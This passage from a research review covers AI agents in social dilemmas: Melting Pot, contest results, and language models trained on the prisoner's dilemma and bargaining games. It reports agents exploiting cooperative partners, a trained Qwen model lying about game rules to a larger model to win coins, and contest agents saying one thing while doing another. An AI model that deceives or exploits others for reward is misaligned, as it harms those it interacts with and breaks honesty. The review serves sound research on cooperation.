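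The prisoner's dilemma is a better test of exploitation. Prosocial A3C agents earned 20.0 each with their training partners but 6.3 when two of the eight players were strangers who defected. They earned 13.7 when the two strangers cooperated, so nearly half of the drop was not due to defection. That share was about two fifths for V-MPO and about two thirds for OPRE.

The rules of this world may explain part of the remaining loss. Whoever earns less in an exchange loses its tokens and sits out for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, so a player that exploits a cooperator stays in the game while its victim sits out. If the two earn the same, the player that fired the beam stays. Which of two cooperators stays makes little difference to the reward of an agent trained on the group's average, but a large difference to an agent scored on its own reward. This could be why a single prosocial agent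 earned only 5.7 among seven cooperators, even though hardly anyone there would exploit it.

Prosocial agents did poorly even with partners that retaliated against defection. In another test, one agent joined seven grim reciprocators, which in this version start defecting only after a second defection against them. The designers expected the visiting agent to do best by cooperating until shortly before the end. But the selfish A3C agent earned 52.3 and the prosocial one 8.7. A visitor that exploited each bot twice would earn 7 × 2 × 4 = 56 before they all started defecting, so the bots' tolerance of a first defection may have made exploitation profitable. Leibo and colleagues report the agents' rewards but not their moves, so this explanation is uncertain.

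The prosocial agents may instead have scored low because of the credit problem that Xu and colleagues blamed for poor results in Cleanup: a shared reward also rewards an agent for what others do. In a group of nine, an agent that claims a resource receives only a ninth of the resulting reward in training, and an idle agent receives the same amount. Leibo and colleagues call this the "lazy agent" problem.

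The two explanations predict different results with familiar partners. An agent that is too trusting should do well with its training partners and badly with defectors, as in the prisoner's dilemma, while one that has not learned the task should do badly with everyone. In Territory, prosocial A3C agents earned about a quarter as much as selfish ones even in their own group, which fits the credit problem and cannot be due to unfamiliar defectors. Both explanations are probably right, but for different environments, so an overall average of prosocial agents' scores is of little use for judging whether their cooperation was conditional.

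Cleanup was the main exception to the prosocial agents' poor record. They were the only agents that learned to do significantly better than random play there. With the bot that cleans if another player does, prosocial V-MPO agents earned 250.5 each, compared with 65.8 for selfish ones and 160.3 for the exploiter. Their reward fell to 28.4 with three free-riders, so they had not found a way to protect their cooperation.

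The bots usually earned more beside prosocial agents than beside selfish ones, except in environments where the prosocial agents had never learned the task and so were little help. In Chicken, the bots as a group earned much more, but their returns were slightly less equal, probably because only some of them found a prosocial agent to exploit. These figures come only from tests with at least as many bots as agents. They are consistent with generosity, but a defector that gains at a cooperator's expense also raises the background return.

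### The second version

Agapiou and colleagues repeated the comparison in Melting Pot 2.0 with three training runs per algorithm in each world. A3C, which they renamed ACB, rose from last place to first, and OPRE fell from second place to last. They think most of ACB's improvement came from a component that rescales rewards, since only V-MPO had used it in 2021.

Prosocial agents again scored lower overall, but there were more exceptions. They did best in Cleanup, the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt and two versions of Commons Harvest. They had mostly done badly in the 2021 tests of the prisoner's dilemma and Stag Hunt. The second version changed the worlds, the bots and the training set-up together, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. The reversal at least weakens the general claim that strangers will exploit prosocial agents. Agapiou and colleagues tuned the algorithms only lightly,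 and describe the scores as a rough guide to what standard methods can achieve.

The Coin Game gave the most misleading scores. None of the algorithms learned to cooperate, but all received high normalised scores because the random player had earned such a large negative reward that defection scored well by comparison. Agapiou and colleagues noticed this by watching the agents play.

More recent work has used the suite for other questions. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents on five Melting Pot games, including Cleanup and the prisoner's dilemma, and tests them on a sixth, so both the game and the partners are unfamiliar. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), a method that predicts a partner's intentions did better than competing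 methods when paired with Melting Pot's own bots in a two-player mining game. The players share a goal, so the result shows how well the method coordinates with a stranger, not whether it would resist exploiting one. *SocialJax* (2025) reimplements several of the social dilemmas, and *OpenSocialJax* (2026) adds environments that keep changing.

### The 2023 contest

A public contest showed what people would do if they had a strong incentive to raise the focal score. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Melting Pot Contest*, describe its design and results. The organisers chose four worlds:

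- The eight-player prisoner's dilemma.
- Cleanup, with seven players.
- Territory: Rooms, in which nine players start in separate rooms, claim walls for income, and can break into other rooms and remove players permanently.
- Allelopathic Harvest, in which 16 players plant and eat berries. Berries ripen faster if most plants have the same colour, but the players prefer different colours.

Teams could practise on 22 public tests. For the final ranking, the organisers ran each submission 80 times on each of 51 held-out tests with bots that the teams had not seen. Of the 73 teams that submitted agents in the first phase, 23 reached the final evaluation, and 8 of these scored above the best Melting Pot 2.0 baseline.

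The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's own goals in ways that also promote social welfare. But they ranked the teams by focal score, which measures only how well the agents achieved their own goals. They had hoped to make individual success and social welfare coincide by choosing tests in which an agent could do well for itself and for the group.

The winning team wrote a separate program for each world and used no learning. In Territory, much of the effort went into telling its own side from outsiders. Each of its agents begins the game by turning and firing the claiming beam in a fixed sequence, and a neighbour that does not do the same must be a bot. When two players first see each other later in the game, they fire the beam again as a signal. A player that fires it more than eight times must also be a bot, because a focal player has only eight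 others to greet. The agents then try to remove any bots they can reach while staying out of the bots' firing range.

This is conditional cooperation in a sense, but the condition is whether the partner is a focal player, not how it has behaved. The agents would exclude a bot even if it had harmed nobody, and would accept another focal player before it had done anything cooperative. A reciprocator could also be hostile to the bots, but only after they had attacked or trespassed.

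In Cleanup, the winning team's agents line up along a wall, and after 35 steps the two nearest the water become cleaners. A cleaner switches to eating if it has seen no dirt for 20 steps, or if it has seen two or three other players in the water. It goes back to cleaning when the apples run out. These cleaners stop contributing when others contribute and start again when nobody does, which is roughly the opposite of reciprocity. This can be a sensible way to share work, since extra cleaners add little, but it leaves a generous bot doing most of the cleaning.

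The same team's agents preferred to collect defection tokens in the prisoner's dilemma and interacted with the nearest player without checking which side that player was on. Trivedi and colleagues analyzed eight submissions and estimated that the winner had the lowest ability in this game; it won because of its results in other games.

Other teams used a wider range of strategies:

- A team called monkey_king wrote rules for the prisoner's dilemma under which an agent seeks cooperation until it has suffered repeated defections (five in the final version) and then defects. This is ordinary reciprocity with a good deal of patience.
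- MeltingTeam considered it ideal to cooperate with focal players and defect against everyone else, but its agents could not easily tell them apart from images. It trained them to cooperate with everybody instead, because this gave a better average score than always defecting.
- The team called rookie wanted the same distinction. In Allelopathic Harvest, its agents were supposed to mark themselves with an unpopular colour, but a mix-up between red and blue spoiled the plan.

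At least two teams had thus worked out the strategy with the highest focal score in the earlier calculation. MeltingTeam's agents cooperated more widely because they could not discriminate between partners. Their cooperation with strangers is therefore weak evidence that learning agents generally tend to be fair.

Among the top 12 submissions, Trivedi and colleagues found that teams with high focal returns often had poor background returns. The problem was worse for hand-written programs than for trained agents. In one recording from Territory, two focal players removed the only bot and then shared the territory between themselves. The two focal players did cooperate with each other, so this would have looked like successful cooperation if judged by the focal score alone.

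A recording from Cleanup is harder to judge. The bots would clean if one focal player did. The focal players lined up to recognise each other, got the bots to start cleaning, and then switched to eating apples. Trivedi and colleagues do not consider this necessarily antisocial, since someone has to eat the apples. But the focal players took advantage of the bots' reciprocity by cleaning just enough to trigger it.

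The contest's background returns are also ambiguous, because the tests included free-riders, aggressors and unconditional defectors as well as cooperators. A team that defended itself well would also have lowered these bots' average reward. The comparison would be more informative if it separated the bots by type and gave most weight to how well the cooperators fared. The recordings help here because they show what the focal players did to particular bots.

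Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have anticipated hand-written programs that exploit the difference between focal and background players. They also recommended more varied tests, rankings that prevent a team from winning by doing well in only a few worlds, and several measures of social welfare. The organisers planned a successor contest in an environment called Concordia for agents based on language models.

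### Did the best teams need to cooperate?

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, reanalysed the contest results to find out which abilities explained the scores. The organisers had labelled each of the 51 tests with its social demands, such as reciprocity, forgiveness or following a convention. Tešić and colleagues started with 16 of these labels and reduced them to seven by removing duplicates and any label that was not associated with lower scores.

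They then estimated eight numbers for each submission. Seven are abilities, each the submission's chance of meeting one demand when a test includes it. The eighth is a "base chance", which replaces an ability when the test doesn't include the corresponding demand. The model predicts a score by multiplying seven numbers, one for each possible demand.

Suppose a submission has a base chance of 0.95 and a reciprocity ability of 0.6. In a test with none of the seven demands, the predicted score is 0.95⁷, or about 0.70. If the test requires only reciprocity, the predicted score is 0.95⁶ × 0.6, or about 0.44. Because the score is a product, strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another.

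The researchers fitted the model to most of the data and checked its predictions on the rest. For most submissions, it predicted scores better than a simple average. For several, the labels explained little of the variation in scores, so the researchers compared abilities only among submissions for which the model explained more than a quarter of it.

High-scoring submissions had clearly higher base chances, meaning they did especially well where the seven social demands were absent, but they did not consistently have greater social abilities. Some lower-scoring submissions had higher estimates for reciprocity, following conventions and dealing with newcomers. Several trained submissions, not only hand-written programs, had high base chances. Tešić and colleagues think it plausible that the leading teams gained much of their advantage in tests that did not reward cooperation.

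The finding fits the contest recordings, but the method partly favours it. Several of the demands are rare, so the prediction for most tests includes the base chance many times. Raising the base chance from 0.90 to 0.95 increases the predicted score in a test without demands from about 0.48 to 0.70. A submission that scores well overall will therefore tend to receive a high base chance, whatever the reason for its success. The result that lower-ranked submissions sometimes did better on reciprocity is more informative.

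Tešić and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are sparse and overlap, which makes some ability estimates imprecise. They found almost no differences in forgiveness or teaching, possibly because too few tests required them. The model also does not account for which world a test took place in, so an ability estimate may partly reflect skill at Cleanup or Territory. The data come from a single contest.

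The model is also limited because it uses only focal scores. Its estimate of reciprocity measures how much a submission earned in tests labelled as requiring reciprocity, not whether it returned the bots' cooperation. Focal players could also raise that estimate by getting a reciprocating bot to clean and then eating the apples themselves.

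## Language models trained on the same games

Most agents in the experiments so far started as randomly initialized networks, so any cooperation had to come from the game, the reward or the training partners. A language model has been trained on a large amount of human text, which probably includes explanations of the prisoner's dilemma and tit-for-tat. Its developers have usually trained it further to be helpful. If it cooperates, it may have learned to do so before the experiment.

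Prompting a model to play a game mostly measures the effects of its earlier training. Training experiments also adjust the model's weights according to the rewards it earns in the game, so researchers can compare its play before and after this training.

How often a model initially cooperates can depend on trivial details. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) created partners with different cooperation rates at the start of training by changing only the labels for the two actions. The same model, Gemma-2-2b, cooperated with a probability of about 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, depending on the labels. A cooperative first move from such a model is therefore weak evidence of a stable disposition.

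### How training removes cooperation

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in self-play, using their own payoffs as the reward. The models played a game several times from the same starting conditions, and the learning algorithm reinforced choices that led to higher total payoffs than the other attempts did.

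One game was ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. The researchers left out its name and called the actions A and B, so that the models would be less likely to recognise it. The other two games were about dividing goods:

- Split No-Comm is a version of the negotiation game that Duque and colleagues used, with the same rule for sharing items in proportion to the players' requests. Two players divide hats, books and balls, asking for up to ten of each. An item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both players know all the values.
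- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and coins are worth 10 each to the player with the winning hand and 1 each to the other. The players exchange messages before making their requests, and then see each other's hands.

In both dividing games, the players earn the most in total if each item goes to whoever values it more. This requires each player to give up items now and trust the partner to do the same when the values are reversed.

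Every model learned to play greedily in all three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them at first scored higher than they would have under mutual defection, but lost this advantage as training went on. In the dividing games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy players before falling back, while the Llama and Gemma models started with low scores and went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the trained models told the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins. Being honest barely lowered their scores, because a partner that asks for everything does so regardless of what it is told.

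Garcia Segura and colleagues got the same result with pairs of Gemma-2-2b models, which ended in mutual defection in all five training runs. Together, the two studies are good evidence that starting out cooperative does not protect a model from the pressures that lead other naive learners to defect.

Weis and colleagues, who trained small networks from scratch, are more optimistic that language models will learn to cooperate if they train with varied partners. They argue that this should work because language models can already adapt to a partner within a single interaction. The results from Piche and colleagues don't contradict this, since their models trained only with current or earlier versions of themselves. The small networks also defected when they trained only with another learner.

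### Moral rewards

One way to counter this pressure is to change the reward. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained Gemma2-2b on the prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on two moral theories. The utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward penalises the model for defecting against a partner that cooperated in the previous round, and is otherwise neutral. The model trained against either tit-for-tat or another learning model.

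Models trained on the utilitarian reward cooperated whatever their partner had done, while those trained on the deontological reward mostly defected after their partner defected.

The utilitarian result is expected, because a reward that counts both players' payoffs equally favours cooperating even with a defector. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), which studies language models in dilemmas where moral norms conflict with payoffs, cites earlier findings that moral training can encourage cooperation but also make models easier to exploit.

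The deontological result is harder to interpret. The rule forbids exploiting a cooperator, but the model receives the same reward whether it forgives a defector or retaliates. Its retaliation must come from something else, such as its earlier training or habits it learned elsewhere in the game. A different model trained on the same rule might forgive. Adding the game's own payoff to the reward would create an incentive to retaliate.

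Tennant and colleagues also trained a model on its own payoffs until it played selfishly, then switched to a moral reward, and the model unlearned its selfish strategy. The selfish phase had largely removed whatever cooperation the model had from earlier training, so the later cooperation is more likely to have come from the moral reward.

Some of the moral strategies also carried over to four other two-player games. *MoralReason* (2025), which trains models on moral reasoning rather than on choices alone, objects that the test games are too similar to the training game to show real generalisation. The objection is strongest for the utilitarian models, because a model that had only learned to pick the cooperative option would do well in several such games. A conditional strategy is harder to transfer because the model has to respond to the partner's last move, but a habit of copying that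 move could be enough if each game presents it in the same way.

A model can also acquire a preference without playing for rewards. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) calculated the best choices in a version of the prisoner's dilemma for a purely self-interested player and for a morally motivated one, then trained GPT-4o to imitate those choices. This method can test whether a model can adopt a given preference, but not whether playing the game would produce it.

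### Advantage Alignment

Piche and colleagues kept the models' own payoffs as the reward but changed the learning rule to Advantage Alignment. This rule reinforces helping the partner after the agent has done well and harming the partner after the agent has done badly. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct eight times on each game. In about half of the training games, the model played against an earlier version of itself.

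They then tested the trained models with several partners. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated with copies of themselves and with a partner that always cooperated. Against a partner that always defected, the models lost the first round and then defected, as tit-for-tat does.

The table gives average rewards per round in the dividing games, with the first player's reward first. In Split No-Comm, the cooperators and greedy players were fixed programs. Trust-and-Split requires conversation, so its cooperators were models trained on the sum of both players' rewards, and its greedy players were models trained on their own rewards. The 127.5 for two cooperators is calculated from the rules of the game.

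| Pair | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|
| Two cooperators | 127.5 each | 49.9 each |
| Two greedy players | 82.5 each | 27.5 each |
| Cooperator and greedy player | 68.3 / 141.7 | 17.5 / 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment models | 109.8 each | 41.6 each |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperator | 134 / 102.7 | 44.9 / 37.1 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy player | 82.0 / 86.5 | 26.2 / 30.0 |

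The models protected themselves well against greedy players but also seem to have exploited cooperators somewhat. The averages are a little misleading because two of the eight training runs in each dividing game failed and produced greedy models.

We can roughly correct for this by assuming that the failed models behaved like the greedy players in the table. Under that assumption, the six successful models in Split No-Comm earned about 131 each when paired with a cooperator, and the cooperator earned about 114. Two cooperators would have earned 127.5 each, so even the successful models took some advantage of a partner that never retaliated. In Trust-and-Split, the same correction gives both players about 43, so the two failed runs may account for all of the apparent exploitation.

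The learning rule was essential to cooperation. When the researchers removed the Advantage Alignment term but kept the earlier versions as training partners, all three runs in each game ended in greedy play. They also instructed an untrained model to play tit-for-tat. It roughly did so in the prisoner's dilemma but did not achieve robust cooperation in the dividing games.

If the Advantage Alignment term has too much weight, a model can increase the term by making its own results worse, because the term multiplies the two players' advantages and the product of two negative numbers is positive. The researchers therefore used the lowest weight that reliably moved the models away from greedy play. When they tried the method on another model, Olmo3 7B, without retuning it, the model ended up producing malformed replies in all three runs.

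### Models trained to exploit a partner

Fixed defectors are a fairly easy test because they defect openly. Piche and colleagues therefore also trained models to earn as much as possible from a single partner whose weights did not change.

They first trained Qwen-2.5-7B against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that OpenAI released in 2025, in Trust-and-Split. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model began to earn more at the larger one's expense, partly by lying about the rules. When it held scissors and its partner held rock, it would claim that scissors beat rock, conclude that the coins were worth more to it, and tell its partner to ask for fewer. GPT-OSS-120B went along with this. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model from 2025, and saw similar exploitation after about 150 steps, but they did only one training run with that model.

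GPT-OSS-120B's rewards could be those of an unconditional cooperator, but they could also result from deception. A player that gives up coins because it wrongly believes its partner values them more might well stop if it realised it had been deceived. In the researchers' example, the model's written reasoning covered the arithmetic but not whether the partner was lying. Both OpenAI models were running at low reasoning effort, so they might have caught the lie with more time to think.

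The researchers then trained new models against the finished Advantage Alignment models. The new models could not exploit their partners and learned to cooperate. Selfish learners also learn to cooperate with tit-for-tat, so this is good evidence that the Advantage Alignment models retaliated effectively. It doesn't show that the new models learned to reciprocate.

### Steering another model's learning

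Garcia Segura and colleagues trained language models to influence how a partner learns, as M-FOS and SHAPER do with small networks. The transformers behind most language models lack SHAPER's recurrent memory, so the researchers' method, ShapeLLM, puts the memory into the prompt:

1. A shaper and a naive learner, both based on Gemma-2-2b, play 20 rounds of a game. Each replies with a single token that stands for its action.
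2. The naive learner's prompt describes the game and the previous round. The shaper's prompt also contains a running count of each outcome, such as how many times both players have cooperated.
3. After the 20 rounds, the naive learner updates its weights. The shaper's weights stay the same, and its count carries over.
4. After five such episodes, the shaper updates its weights to increase its total reward over all five.

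The table gives average rewards per round after training. The prisoner's dilemma had Axelrod's payoffs, except that exploiting a cooperator earned 4.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
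| Prisoner's dilemma, with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The shaper scored close to the maximum of 4 in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, which means it exploited its partner in about 96% of rounds. This goes well beyond extortion, since the partner could have earned at least 1 by always defecting.

The shaper reached this point in stages. It cooperated often at first, then cut back sharply, held steady for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and finally withdrew most of its remaining cooperation. The partner may have failed to respond because it had almost stopped defecting by then, so it had few chances to learn that defecting earned higher rewards. Shapers took longer to withdraw their cooperation from partners that started out less cooperative, but exploited them almost as completely.

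The extra information in the shaper's prompt does not explain the result. When the researchers gave one of two naive learners a count of the outcomes in the current episode, the pair still ended in mutual defection. In Chicken, the learner with the count usually did better than its partner at first, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers changed the partner's action labels, which changed the partner's initial behaviour.

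The last two rows of the table show that a shaper can also lead its partner to an outcome that benefits both. In Stag Hunt, 90% of the runs with two naive learners ended with both players hunting hare, the safe option. With a shaper, every run ended with both hunting stag. The shaper did not need to value its partner's payoff to do this, because hunting stag together also gave the shaper its own highest payoff.

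In the modified prisoner's dilemma, the researchers raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6, which made it more attractive than exploitation. The shaper then led its partner to cooperate and cooperated in return. The researchers also considered rewarding the shaper with the sum of both payoffs, but found that this shifted the equilibrium to the shaper cooperating and its partner defecting.

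In all these games, the shaper steered its partner towards the outcome that gave the shaper the highest reward. The partners were always naive learners, so the results do not show whether two language-model shapers would cooperate with each other, as some small networks trained for shaping do.

### Strangers in the Concordia contest

The organisers of the Melting Pot contest had planned a successor, which took place in late 2024. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and results. All the agents ran on the same model, Gemma 2 9B, and nobody trained it on the games. Each team wrote a program around the model that could store memories, do calculations and query the model before choosing an action. The contest is therefore evidence about prompting and program design, but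 it tested language models with unfamiliar partners much more broadly than the training experiments did.

Concordia is a text-based simulation. Agents describe in ordinary language what they want to do, and a "game master", also based on a language model, decides what happens. The contest used five settings:

- Friends choose which pub to visit.
- Merchants haggle over fruit.
- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
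- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages.
- Contestants on a reality show discuss and then play games such as the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and Stag Hunt.

As in Melting Pot, the agents under test were sometimes the majority and sometimes visitors among the organisers' characters. The organisers designed most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding gains for both sides, because they did not want to reward agents for exploiting cooperative strangers. They also included some uncooperative characters to see whether agents would adapt.

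Twenty-five teams submitted final agents, which the organisers tested on 14 new scenarios. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did significantly better than the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent".

Scores were about 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade. The lowest-scoring agents were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour, which the organisers define as recognising uncooperative actions and responding with suitable sanctions. This is close to retaliation in reciprocity, so an inability to punish defection may have contributed to their low scores. Agents also commonly lost sight of their goals, made selfish decisions, or said one thing and did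 another.

The organisers then had the leading agents play each other and the baseline. The leader of the first phase chose a "personality" to counter each opponent. It came last of the six on the main rating, behind the baseline, but fourth under other ranking methods. The winner, which had been fourth in the first phase, looked for common ground with the other agents while tracking its own expected profit.

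Some teams again tried to identify copies of their own agent. One program looked for clones to cooperate with, and another changed its strategy depending on whether allies were present. They finished 20th and 23rd of 26, counting the baseline. In the Melting Pot contest, by contrast, the winning team relied heavily on recognising its own side.

Several teams reported that their agents had done much better on the practice scenarios, so the teams may have tailored their programs too closely to those scenarios. Gemma 2 9B is a small model by current standards, and many of the agents' failures, such as losing sight of a goal, seem to come from limited ability. A stronger model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it might also be better at finding partners to exploit.
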